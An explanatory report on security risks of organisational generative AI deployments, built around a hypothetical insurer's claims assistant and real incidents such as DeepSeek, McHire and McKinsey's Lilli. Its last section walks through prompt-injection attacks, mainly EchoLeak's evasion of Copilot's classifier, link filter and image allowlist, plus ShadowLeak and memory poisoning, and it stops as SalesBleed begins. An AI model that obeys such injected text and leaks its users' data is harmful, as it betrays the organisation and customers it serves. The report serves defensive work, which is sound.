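# Security risks to organisations that use generative AI: weak systems, attacks, and human and management error

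## The parts of a generative AI deployment and the sources of security risk

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or sound using patterns learned from large collections of examples. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many organisations have gone from letting staff chat with such software to connecting it to their own files, mailboxes and payment systems. Most of the security risk comes with those connections. An outsider may trick the software into revealing data, a flaw in the surrounding programs may let an intruder in, or an employee or manager may expose the data with no outsider involved.

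A generative AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text (or images and sound) and produces a continuation. A model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so an organisation that uses generative AI runs a deployment, which consists of the model and the instructions, data, tools, accounts, servers and people that the organisation connects to it.

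### What an organisation runs

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI claims assistant. The assistant reads customers' emails and policy files, queries the claims database, sends email, and approves payments of up to £500 on its own. Larger claims go to a human claims handler.

| Part | What it does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text in response to text | A language model that an outside supplier runs |
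| Hidden context | Reaches the model without the user seeing it: system instructions, tool descriptions, fetched documents | Rules on tone, payment limits and signs of fraud |
| Retrieval store | Holds documents from which a search program picks passages for the model's input | Policy wordings and customer files |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one exchange for use in later ones | "Second water claim this year" |
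| Tools | Carry out actions that the model's output requests | Database query, email, payment |
| Accounts and keys | Prove to other systems that a program may use them | A database login, a mailbox, a payment key |
| Servers | Run the other parts and connect them | The program that runs the assistant, and an MCP server for the claims database |
| Outside suppliers | Provide parts that the organisation does not build | The model company, the cloud host, the maker of the email tool |
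| Users | Write requests and rely on the answers | Customers and claims handlers |
| Managers and administrators | Decide what to connect, set access rights, respond to alarms | The head of claims and the IT department |

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to models.

Suppose a customer emails the insurer to say that a pipe has burst, and attaches a plumber's invoice for £320. The mail server passes the email to an orchestrating program, which is ordinary software. The program combines several items into one long input: the system instructions, descriptions of the tools, a memory note about the customer, passages on water damage from the retrieval store, and the email itself. It sends this input to the model supplier, with a key that identifies the insurer as a paying client. The model returns text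 that includes a request, in an agreed format, to look up the claim. The program logs in to the claims database under the assistant's account, runs the query, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The model's next output contains a request to pay £320, and the one after that contains a reply to the customer. The program makes the payment, sends the reply and saves a short note in memory.

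An agent is software that works in this loop, where a model chooses actions, tools carry them out and the results return to the model. The model in the example produced only text. Ordinary programs acted on that text in the database and at the bank, with whatever rights the insurer had given their accounts. The customer's email, which anyone could have written, reached the model in the same input as the insurer's own rules.

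Some specialists conclude that the weak points are in the system around the model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, one panellist wrote that "the model is not where the vulnerability is" and located it in the wider AI system. Survey evidence also suggests this. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each.

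A hijacked interface probably leaves clearer traces than a manipulated model, so the survey may undercount problems in the model itself. The panellist also overstates the case. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) point out that some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model or its training data, which makes them hard to fix. An organisation that rents its model can do little about these vulnerabilities except limit what the model's output can trigger.

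### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists describe harm as the loss of one or more of three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that data stays secret, and the insurer loses it when the assistant quotes one customer's medical report to another. Integrity means that data and actions stay correct, and the insurer loses it when the assistant pays a plumber's invoice twice. Availability means that the service stays usable, and the insurer loses it when a flood of junk email uses up the monthly allowance of model calls and delays real claims.

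A threat is anyone or anything that could cause such harm, including a fraudster who wants payouts, a tired claims handler or a failing disk. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can act on. For example, the assistant's database account is a vulnerability if it can read every customer's claims when each request concerns only one customer. The *vulnerability* entry in NIST's security glossary also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, and weaknesses that a threat source merely triggers. An insurer with no rule about who may widen the assistant's access therefore has a vulnerability even if all its code is correct, and an accident can trigger the same weakness that an attacker would look for.

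An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker places instructions in text the model reads. A fraudster might send a claim containing a line, invisible to human readers, that tells the assistant to pay him. An error is an act or omission that causes unintended harm, such as an administrator mistyping the payment limit as £5,000.

Risk brings in frequency and cost. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define it as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Where the harm is money, one can multiply:

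expected yearly loss = expected events per year × average cost per event

If the assistant wrongly pays £300 twice a month, the expected loss is 24 × £300 = £7,200 a year. If a leak of the whole claims database would cost £5 million and the insurer expects one every fifty years, the expected loss is 0.02 × £5 million = £100,000 a year. (These figures are invented.) The averages don't show that a single £5 million loss might close the insurer, which can absorb £300 mistakes indefinitely.

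A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harmful event less frequent or less severe. The payment service could reject every payment above £500, whatever the model outputs. The insurer could also have a handler confirm each new bank account, although a handler who confirms three hundred a day will stop checking them properly. Gipiškis and colleagues count an inadequate safeguard as a possible source of risk in its own right.

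### Least privilege

Least privilege, which means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs, is a safeguard that applies to almost every part of the deployment. To handle the burst-pipe claim, the assistant needs only to read one customer's claim and policy, write to the email address on file, and pay at most £500 into the bank account on file. The insurer can enforce these limits outside the model. The orchestrating program opens a database session that covers only the customer whose email it is handling, and closes the session when the reply goes out. A hidden instruction to list all claims can then retrieve only that customer's claim, however persuasive the wording. A sentence in the system instructions that forbids reading other customers' files gives much weaker protection, because it is just more text in the model's input.

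The price is engineering work, plus an assistant that sometimes fails at legitimate requests (a couple with separate policies who claim together, say).

Organisations seem to fall well short of this principle. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article on the same breach study, Limor Kessem writes that the accounts of AI agents often have elevated privileges and that fewer than half of organisations actively secure such non-human accounts. Among organisations that reported an attack on their AI models or applications, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the study, only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data, which would leave about 60% without them. The difference between 60% and 92% is weak evidence that access controls prevent breaches, because the two questions may have been worded differently and an organisation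 that has just found an intruder in its AI system probably judges its own controls more harshly.

### Weak systems, deliberate attacks, and error

These harms have three kinds of cause. The first is weak systems, which have flaws or unsafe settings in the model, the software around it or the connections between them. The second is attacks by people who mean to steal, defraud or disrupt. The third is human and management error, which covers mistakes by staff who use or administer the deployment, and bad decisions or failures to decide by those who run the organisation.

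This division is older than generative AI. According to Rolling Thunder Security, a 2012 NIST guide to risk assessment separated adversarial, accidental and structural threat sources, where "structural" means failures of equipment or software. Companies describe their exposure in similar terms today. In a quarterly filing of 30 April 2026, reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a company warns in a single sentence of software bugs and misconfigurations, cyber-attacks on its personnel, and "employee, contractor, AI agent, or vendor error or malfeasance".

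A single incident often requires a weak system, an attack, and human or management error. Suppose the insurer's head of claims wants the assistant running before the winter storms and skips the access review, so the assistant keeps a developer's account that can read the whole database. The email tool accepts any recipient address. In January a fraudster submits a claim containing hidden instructions, and the assistant emails four hundred customers' files to an address he controls. An alert reaches a claims handler, who has seen dozens of false alarms that week and closes it.

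Without the fraudster, the weaknesses would have done no harm unless an accident triggered them. If the account had had narrower access, he would have received only his own claim. If the email tool had accepted only addresses on file, the other customers' data would not have left the organisation. On an incident form with room for only one cause, the security team would probably write "attack" where an auditor would write "no access review". The three groups therefore classify causes, and one incident can have several. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 28 earlier reviews and research agendas, describes a similar mix of interrelated obstacles to adopting generative AI: technical unreliability, societal and ethical risks that include malicious misuse, and a lack of governance.

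The hardest case to classify is an agent that does damage without being attacked, such as an assistant that pays the right sum to the wrong customer. The faulty output is a weakness of the system, but somebody also decided to let the assistant make payments without a check. Recording the event as "AI error" hides that decision, which is the cause the insurer could fix within a week.

### How published classifications treat people

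Published classifications of AI risk mostly use other categories, and errors by staff and managers often don't fit neatly into any of them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from MIT, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Its security subdomain covers exploitable flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware. The examples there are all technical weaknesses or attacks, such as faulty code libraries, unreliable external tools, tampered training data and prompts that break a model's safety rules. The leak of confidential material by Samsung employees using ChatGPT appears under privacy, and excessive trust in AI appears under human-computer interaction. The governance failure subdomain mainly concerns regulation and oversight that lag behind the technology, so a manager's error, such as the head of claims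 skipping the access review, has no obvious place in the repository.

Human error does appear in a second scheme, in which Slattery and colleagues code each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Intentional human acts after deployment make up 18% of the coded risks, and unintentional human acts after deployment 4%. These shares don't show how often staff make mistakes, because they count entries in documents about AI risk of every kind, from bias to weapons, and the repository holds no data on likelihood. They do suggest that people who write about AI risk think more about malice than about carelessness.

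*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) is now mostly of historical interest. It reports on a one-day workshop at Google in June 2023, which Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison co-organised. It lists attacks that generative AI makes easier, such as tailored phishing emails and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or voices), and vulnerabilities of the models, such as invented facts and unpredictable behaviour. People appear in these lists as attackers, as targets of deception or as users who trust the models too much, like the New York lawyer whose court filing cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lists don't include mistakes in setting up or managing a system, such as misconfiguring an account or approving a launch too early.

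*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sets out a more recent scheme, the AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy, which has nine domains and 53 sub-threats. It is wider than the ranked list of language-model weaknesses from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Huwyler ties the domains to kinds of business loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational), which helps anyone who has to estimate their cost. He also tested the scheme on 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, received between May and November 2025. All of them fitted the scheme, and 81 (61%) were classed as "Misuse".

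The misuse domain is very broad, covering prompt injection, deepfakes and shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved. A fraudster who manipulates the claims assistant, one who imitates a policyholder's voice on the phone and a handler who pastes a customer file into an unapproved chatbot would all count as misuse, although the insurer would need a different safeguard against each. Staff and management error has no domain of its own. The categories were wide enough to hold every incident, but that does not show that they distinguish between causes.

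An older taxonomy of operational cyber security risks, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2010), is better on this point. It has one class for "actions of people", with subclasses for inadvertent acts, deliberate acts and inaction, and another for failed internal processes. The skipped access review fits either class.

### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

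A threat to an AI system is different from an attack made with AI, and a breach can involve either without the other. A swindler who uses AI to imitate a voice is deceiving a person, and could do so even if the targeted insurer had no AI. A fraudster who hides instructions in a claim to mislead the insurer's AI system can type them by hand, without using AI. Some attacks involve both, as when an attacker uses one model to write thousands of variants of an email meant to mislead another model.

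The NIST draft by Megas and colleagues separates protecting an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure") from withstanding attacks that use AI ("Thwart"). The draft is not final. In November 2026, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

This confusion does most harm in breach statistics, because one study can supply several figures that all sound like "AI breaches". IBM's headline figure for 2026 is that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These breaches cost $6 million on average, against $4.99 million for breaches overall. More than 20% of the organisations studied had breaches that targeted their own AI models or applications. Cybersecurity Dive reports from the same study that shadow AI, whose users may have meant no harm, played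 a part in 43% of security incidents. The three percentages cannot be added together because they are shares of different things: malicious breaches, organisations and security incidents. None of them gives the chance that an organisation with a claims assistant will suffer a breach, since all 602 organisations in the study had already had one.

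## Weaknesses in the software, servers and access rights around the model

Many documented exposures of AI systems could be found without any knowledge of AI. An administrator left a database without a password, or nobody deleted an old test account, and an outsider could read whatever the system had stored. The data stored by generative AI systems is often unusually sensitive, because people type business plans, medical details and passwords into chats that the software logs.

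### Databases and model servers open to the internet

A server accepts connections on numbered ports, each leading to one program. Web pages normally use two of these ports. A database should accept connections only from inside the organisation's own network and require a login even there.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just drawn worldwide attention, was running a database that anyone could reach from the internet without a password. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, identified about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of which led to harmless pages. They then looked beyond the two usual web ports and found two more that led to the database, which ran on ClickHouse, software that many companies use to store logs. An intruder needed only a browser, because the database's built-in web page accepted any command in SQL, the standard database language.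 One table held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the search had taken the researchers only minutes.

Wiz only listed what was in DeepSeek's database. It concluded that an intruder could have taken full control of the database and perhaps read passwords and other files from the server, depending on the database's settings. DeepSeek closed the access soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had found the database first.

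Model servers can be open in the same way. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests), and that only 2% required a login at the web level (HTTP authentication). Some of the others may check a key inside the program, and some are probably hobby projects with nothing of value behind them, so the count is an upper limit on the number of endpoints that expose something of value. If a server is open, a stranger can run the model at the owner's expense. If the endpoint belongs to an assistant with a retrieval store, the stranger may also be able to question it about the stored documents.

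### Cloud misconfiguration

A company that rents storage or a database from a cloud provider controls who can read it through settings, and one wrong setting can expose the data despite every other precaution. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an open storage bucket (a container for files in the cloud) belonging to the AI service 302.ai. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody had confirmed malicious access. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports that it also held business documents. An organisation that uses such a service can therefore have its staff's conversations exposed even if its own settings are correct.

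The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said that AI had written all its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that in January 2026 researchers found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, the database host, designs such keys to be public, provided that the customer turns on row-level security, which makes the database check whether the requester may see or change each row. Moltbook had not turned it on, so the key gave access to the whole database, including 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained working keys for other companies' services.

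The key also gave write access. After Moltbook's first fix blocked read access to the sensitive tables, the researchers could still edit a live post. Closing every gap took about three hours and several rounds of fixes. The site's readers are agents, so an attacker with write access could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of them would read.

### Default and leaked credentials

McHire is a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Its chatbot, Olivia, made by the software company Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry applied for a job through the site and tried prompt injection on Olivia. This failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies. They then went to the restaurant owners' login page, followed a link for Paradox staff, and logged in with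 123456 as both username and password.

The login made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants, as they explain in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* The more serious flaw behind the login was that the server did not check whether users were entitled to the records they requested. This is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The site fetched each applicant's record by number, and their own test application was numbered about 64 million. When they requested a lower number, the server returned a stranger's name, email address and phone number, along with a token for logging in as that person.

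The widely reported figure of 64 million exposed applicants follows from those record numbers. Paradox disputes the impression this gives, stating in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records contained no candidate's personal information, and that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of them with personal data. If so, fewer than 32 million people were at risk, which is still a very large number. McDonald's also stressed the five records, according to Communications of the ACM, but the count is that low because two well-meaning researchers chose to open only a few.

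Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and Paradox admits it should have deleted the account. The company's penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) had missed the record flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) found that Paradox had also passed two demanding security audits in 2019. Paradox explained that it did not hold contractors to its internal standards at the time.

Krebs also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. The thieves also got cookies, small files that keep a user logged in, with expiry dates as late as December 2025. On some sites, a thief can use such cookies to log in without the password or the second login step. Paradox says few of the passwords still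 worked, but the developer's reuse of passwords casts doubt on its claim that the McHire lapse was an isolated incident.

Developers also leak credentials by leaving them in code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wiz found that 65% of leading AI companies had done so, according to eSecurity Planet's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found Leaking Secrets on GitHub*. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* reports that some of the keys could have given access to private data, running models or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company with 14 members and no public code had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public code repositories had leaked none. The researchers credited the second company's discipline and automated handling of secrets.

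### Flaws in model-serving software

An organisation that runs its own model needs a serving program to load the model, accept requests and return the output. Two popular ones, vLLM and SGLang, had flaws in 2026 that rated 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

Kodem's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker could take over a vLLM server without logging in by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack combined two bugs. Servers normally load programs at random places in memory so that attackers can't predict which addresses to target, but a malformed image caused vLLM to return an error message that revealed a memory address. The video then made a decoding component write past the end of its reserved memory, and the attacker could use this overflow and the revealed address to run any command. The takeover worked against servers that ran video models and accepted requests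 from the internet. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* lists versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 as affected and 0.14.1 as the fix.

The SGLang flaw, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in April, was in a function that ranks search results. To exploit it, an attacker hides commands in a model file and gets the organisation to load it. In both cases, the attacker can then run programs with the rights of the model server. They can probably also read the prompts that pass through the server and any keys stored there, and try to reach other machines.

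An insurer that rents its model has no vLLM server to patch, but it depends on a supplier who may have one. It still runs all the software on its own side. This may explain why the choice between an open-source and a proprietary model made almost no difference in IBM's breach study, which Joos (2026) describes in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*.

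### A database that held the model's instructions

An old type of software flaw gave access to the instructions that govern the model behind Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used its own AI agent to test Lilli, with no login or inside knowledge.

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database. The program safely sent the search words to the database separately from the SQL command. But it copied the names of the request's fields straight into the command, so anyone who chose those names could add commands of their own. This flaw, called SQL injection, is decades older than chatbots,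 and a patient human tester could have found it too. The agent retrieved live data after fifteen attempts, each guided by the error message from the one before, and gained full access in under two hours. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, described the causes as classic failures of application security.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 3.68 million document passages that the agent could reach. The same database held Lilli's system instructions, and the agent could change it as well as read it. A single command could have altered the advice that consultants received, or removed the assistant's restrictions, without a new software release. A monitor that watches only for altered program files would miss such a change. CodeWall's claim that the change leaves no trace in the logs is too strong, because a database can record every change if its administrators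 turn that feature on.

CodeWall has a product to sell, and outsiders cannot confirm its totals because it did not publish the exact requests, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. Some details have also changed in later accounts. For example, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes CodeWall's 95 model and prompt configurations as 95 writable system prompts. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability, said it had fixed it within hours, and reported that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that anyone accessed client data. This does not contradict CodeWall's main claim, which is about what someone could have taken or changed.

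D'Angelo recommends managing system instructions and retrieval settings as carefully as program code, with controls on who may change them. The assistant's database account needs only read access to its instructions.

### Files shared too widely

Adding an assistant makes some older weaknesses more serious, including one found in most large organisations: files that too many people can open. Suppose that in 2019 someone at the insurer shared a salary list with the whole company. The list did little harm while nobody knew which folder it was in. An assistant that searches by meaning will find it the first time an employee asks what claims handlers in Leeds earn. This requires no attacker, and the employee has broken no rule, because she always had permission to open the file.

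A different failure occurs when the retrieval store loses the documents' permissions. The program that fills the store usually logs in with an account that can read everything. It cuts each document into passages, and if it does not also copy the list of people who may read the document, the search program will offer any passage to anyone. *Data Leakage*, by the security company CrowdStrike, points out that the model cannot enforce these permissions itself. It adds that agents make the problem worse, because one conversation may draw on several databases in a combination that is hard to predict.

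The organisation can store the access list with each passage, so that the search program can discard passages the user is not allowed to read before sending the rest to the model. This does not protect the salary list, because the permissions on that file are wrong. Someone has to review file permissions before launch to catch such errors, starting with personnel, legal and medical folders. The review is tedious, and on an old shared drive it may take longer than building the assistant.

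The New Zealand Government's *Security and GenAI* describes a scenario in which an agency tests a public chatbot and finds that a misconfiguration lets the chatbot retrieve privileged information. The agency has already labelled its documents by sensitivity and used the labels to limit the chatbot's answers, so it can fix the problem quickly, before launch. The guidance tells agencies to certify a generative AI system before giving users access, and to make sure that monitoring can identify misuse.

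### Model output passed on unchecked

A model's output deserves the same suspicion as text that a stranger types into a web form, because anyone who can influence the input, for instance by emailing the insurer, can influence the output. Programmers have long known not to trust web forms, but they can easily forget to be as careful with a model's output because it comes from the organisation's own system.

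The damage depends on which program receives the output. A browser may run a script contained in an answer, with the logged-in claims handler's access rights. A database may run a query that reads or deletes other customers' records. A shell, the program that executes typed commands, may run the model's output as commands on the server. Images can also leak data, because many chat windows automatically fetch any image whose web address appears in an answer. If an attacker gets the model to write customer details into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker receives those details when the chat window requests the image.

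Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the August edition of OWASP's (2026) list of the ten most critical risks for language-model applications, although OWASP widened the entry to cover images that load automatically and control codes that affect a developer's terminal. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the fall is a sign that other risks have become more urgent. Expert votes account for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for the rest, so it is a poor guide to how often each problem occurs.

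The defences are mostly old web-security techniques. The program can convert the model's output so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. It can let the model supply only the values in a fixed query, and it can accept only commands on a short approved list. Chat windows can block images from outside addresses. As Lilli's field names showed, a program has to protect every part of a request, including parts that programmers do not usually think of as input.

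### Secrets in hidden context

Some developers put confidential material in the system instructions because they assume users will never see them. But users can often get a model to reveal hidden context, and OWASP now advises developers to treat none of it as secret. The 2025 OWASP entry covered only leaked system instructions. According to Invicti, the 2026 version also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the model's input hidden from the user.

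The harm from leaked instructions depends on what they contain. A rule about polite tone is harmless. If the insurer's instructions list the signs of fraud, a fraudster learns what to leave out of his claim, and he can see from the tool descriptions which actions are worth asking for. A database password in the same text could let him bypass the assistant completely. Organisations can prevent this by keeping passwords and keys in the orchestrating program, which can log in to the database without giving the model the password. Payment limits belong in the payment service, where knowing them does not help anyone exceed them.

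Secrets in a prompt can also leak without anyone tricking the model, because the prompt passes through suppliers' systems. Between July and November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts containing planted secrets to AI services, in a test published by the security company Dragos. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each secret, such as a cloud access key for an empty account, went to one provider in one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed who had leaked it. Strangers used the cloud keys and opened the planted web addresses, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Faisal reports that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it, and that resellers of model access had kept copies of prompts. The two million figure is the number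 of planted secrets and does not measure how likely any one prompt is to leak. Even so, the possibility of a leak is reason enough to keep a password for a claims database out of prompts.

### Cheap requests that cause expensive computation

Model suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose that output costs £10 per million tokens and that an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens, or half a penny. An attacker sends a puzzle that makes the model reason for 60,000 tokens, and phrases it so that the agent goes round its loop twenty times. That single request uses 1.2 million tokens and costs £12. If the insurer allows each user 60 requests an hour, an ordinary heavy user costs it 30p an hour and the attacker £720. (These figures are invented.)

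The traditional defence, a limit on the number of requests, does not distinguish between those two users. OWASP moved this risk from tenth place to sixth and, Invicti reports, now asks for limits on tokens, caps on spending, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when it runs too long. A thief who uses a stolen key also runs up charges on the owner's account, which is one more reason to look for keys in public code.

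A spending cap can help an attacker block the service. The attacker above would use up a single cap of £200 a day in about 17 minutes, and genuine customers would get no service until the next day. Separate caps for each user or customer, with an alarm on total spending, limit the bill without letting one account cut off everyone else. The attacker can still open many accounts, so the insurer also needs some check on who may open one.

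### Standard safeguards and those specific to AI

The New Zealand guidance tells agencies to treat generative AI like any other software, which is nearly enough to deal with the weaknesses in the first half of this table.

| Weakness | Standard practice | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open databases and servers | Logins everywhere, private networks, regular scans from outside | Include model endpoints, retrieval stores and chat logs in the scans |
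| Cloud misconfiguration | Private by default, access checks on each record | Check code that AI wrote for missing access rules |
| Default or leaked credentials | Unique passwords, a second login step, deletion of unused accounts | Search code for AI suppliers' newer key formats |
| Flaws in serving software | A list of installed versions, prompt patching, isolation from other systems | Vet model files before loading them |
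| Instructions that an intruder can rewrite | Read-only accounts, a log of every change | Manage system instructions as code |
| Over-shared files | Permission reviews, sensitivity labels | Filter passages by the user's rights before the model receives them |
| Unchecked output | Safe display, fixed queries, approved commands | Treat the model's own output as untrusted |
| Secrets in hidden context | A separate, protected store for keys | Assume that users can extract everything in the input |
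| Runaway computing cost | Limits on requests | Limits on tokens, money and agent steps |

According to the security company Darktrace, NIST's draft profile also treats prompts, agents and retrieval stores as possible targets for attackers, along with the model itself.

Encryption is also standard practice, but it would have helped less in these cases than many people expect. Disk encryption protects data if someone steals the disk. A running database decrypts its contents for anyone whose query it accepts, and DeepSeek's database accepted queries from anyone. An organisation can encrypt each chat under a key that the database does not hold, but this makes the text harder to search.

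Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these safeguards reduces breaches of AI systems. In the DeepSeek case, a password and a private network would fairly clearly have kept out a stranger with a browser. Testing has a less reassuring record. Paradox's audits and penetration tests missed McHire's flaws, and McKinsey's own scanners found nothing in the more than two years Lilli had been running. Automated scanners are good at recognising known patterns, but to catch an IDOR, a tester usually has to log in as one user and request another user's record. This takes an hour or two and some knowledge of which records each user is allowed to see.

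## Instructions hidden in what the model reads

An insurer's AI assistant that reads email from strangers can be attacked even if the insurer has closed every gap in its databases, servers and file permissions. Anyone can write instructions into an email, and if the model follows them, the attacker can use the assistant's database login, mailbox and payment key without stealing any of them. This is called prompt injection, and OWASP ranked it first in its 2025 list of risks to language-model applications.

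### Why models confuse data with instructions

The insurer's rules and the customer's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show where the email begins, and developers train models to give system instructions priority over text from elsewhere. But this priority is only a tendency learned from examples. Every token goes through the same calculation, whoever wrote it, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the email from steering the output.

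SQL injection, the flaw that exposed McKinsey's Lilli, can be prevented because a program can send values to the database separately from the command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Deleting all instructions from incoming email would not work, because customers write to an insurer to ask for things. "Please pay the plumber directly" is a reasonable request, but the assistant has to determine whether the sender is entitled to make it. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same comparison and warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

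In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. Carroll and Curry tried this on McDonald's recruitment chatbot before they found the easier way in. If the assistant can access only that user's own records, the attacker gains fairly little from a successful injection.

Indirect injection is more dangerous for organisations than direct injection. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for somebody else's assistant to read them. The attacker needs no account, and the assistant acts with the victim's access rights. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 by showing that hidden text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules. The victim may see nothing odd, because the instructions can be in white letters on a white background, which people cannot see but text-extraction programs usually still read.

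An injection can also outlast the conversation in which it arrives. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions in a document could get Google's Gemini to store false information in its long-term memory, which it uses in later conversations. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed some action by the user and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes. If an assistant handles claims unattended, nobody sees those notifications. An email could plant a false note that a customer has already passed the fraud checks, and the note would influence every later claim from that customer, even after someone deleted the email.

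### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, chats and files they are allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which had to get past several of Microsoft's defences.

The researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. This wording got it past the classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, the model put sensitive details from those documents in a web address and included the address in its answer.

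Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link, so the researchers used another. The employee would still have had to click a link, so they had the model present the address as an image, which the chat window tried to load automatically. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received. The request carried the stolen details to the outside server.

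The untrusted input was an email, the private data was whatever Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, and the data left through an automatically loaded image. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against them. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips such links and images from incoming external content, and that organisations can reportedly keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations.

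Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from an AI product in commercial use, although only researchers are known to have used it. Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). EchoLeak was new because the victim had to use Copilot but did not have to click on anything.

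A related attack, ShadowLeak, would have been harder for an employer to notice. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to look for sensitive messages and leak what it found by visiting a web address that contained the information. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request could bypass monitoring on the user's computer and the company network. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

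### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales, and its Agentforce agents work with those records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which turns each enquiry on a public web form into a sales record. In September 2026 the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce that began with this form.

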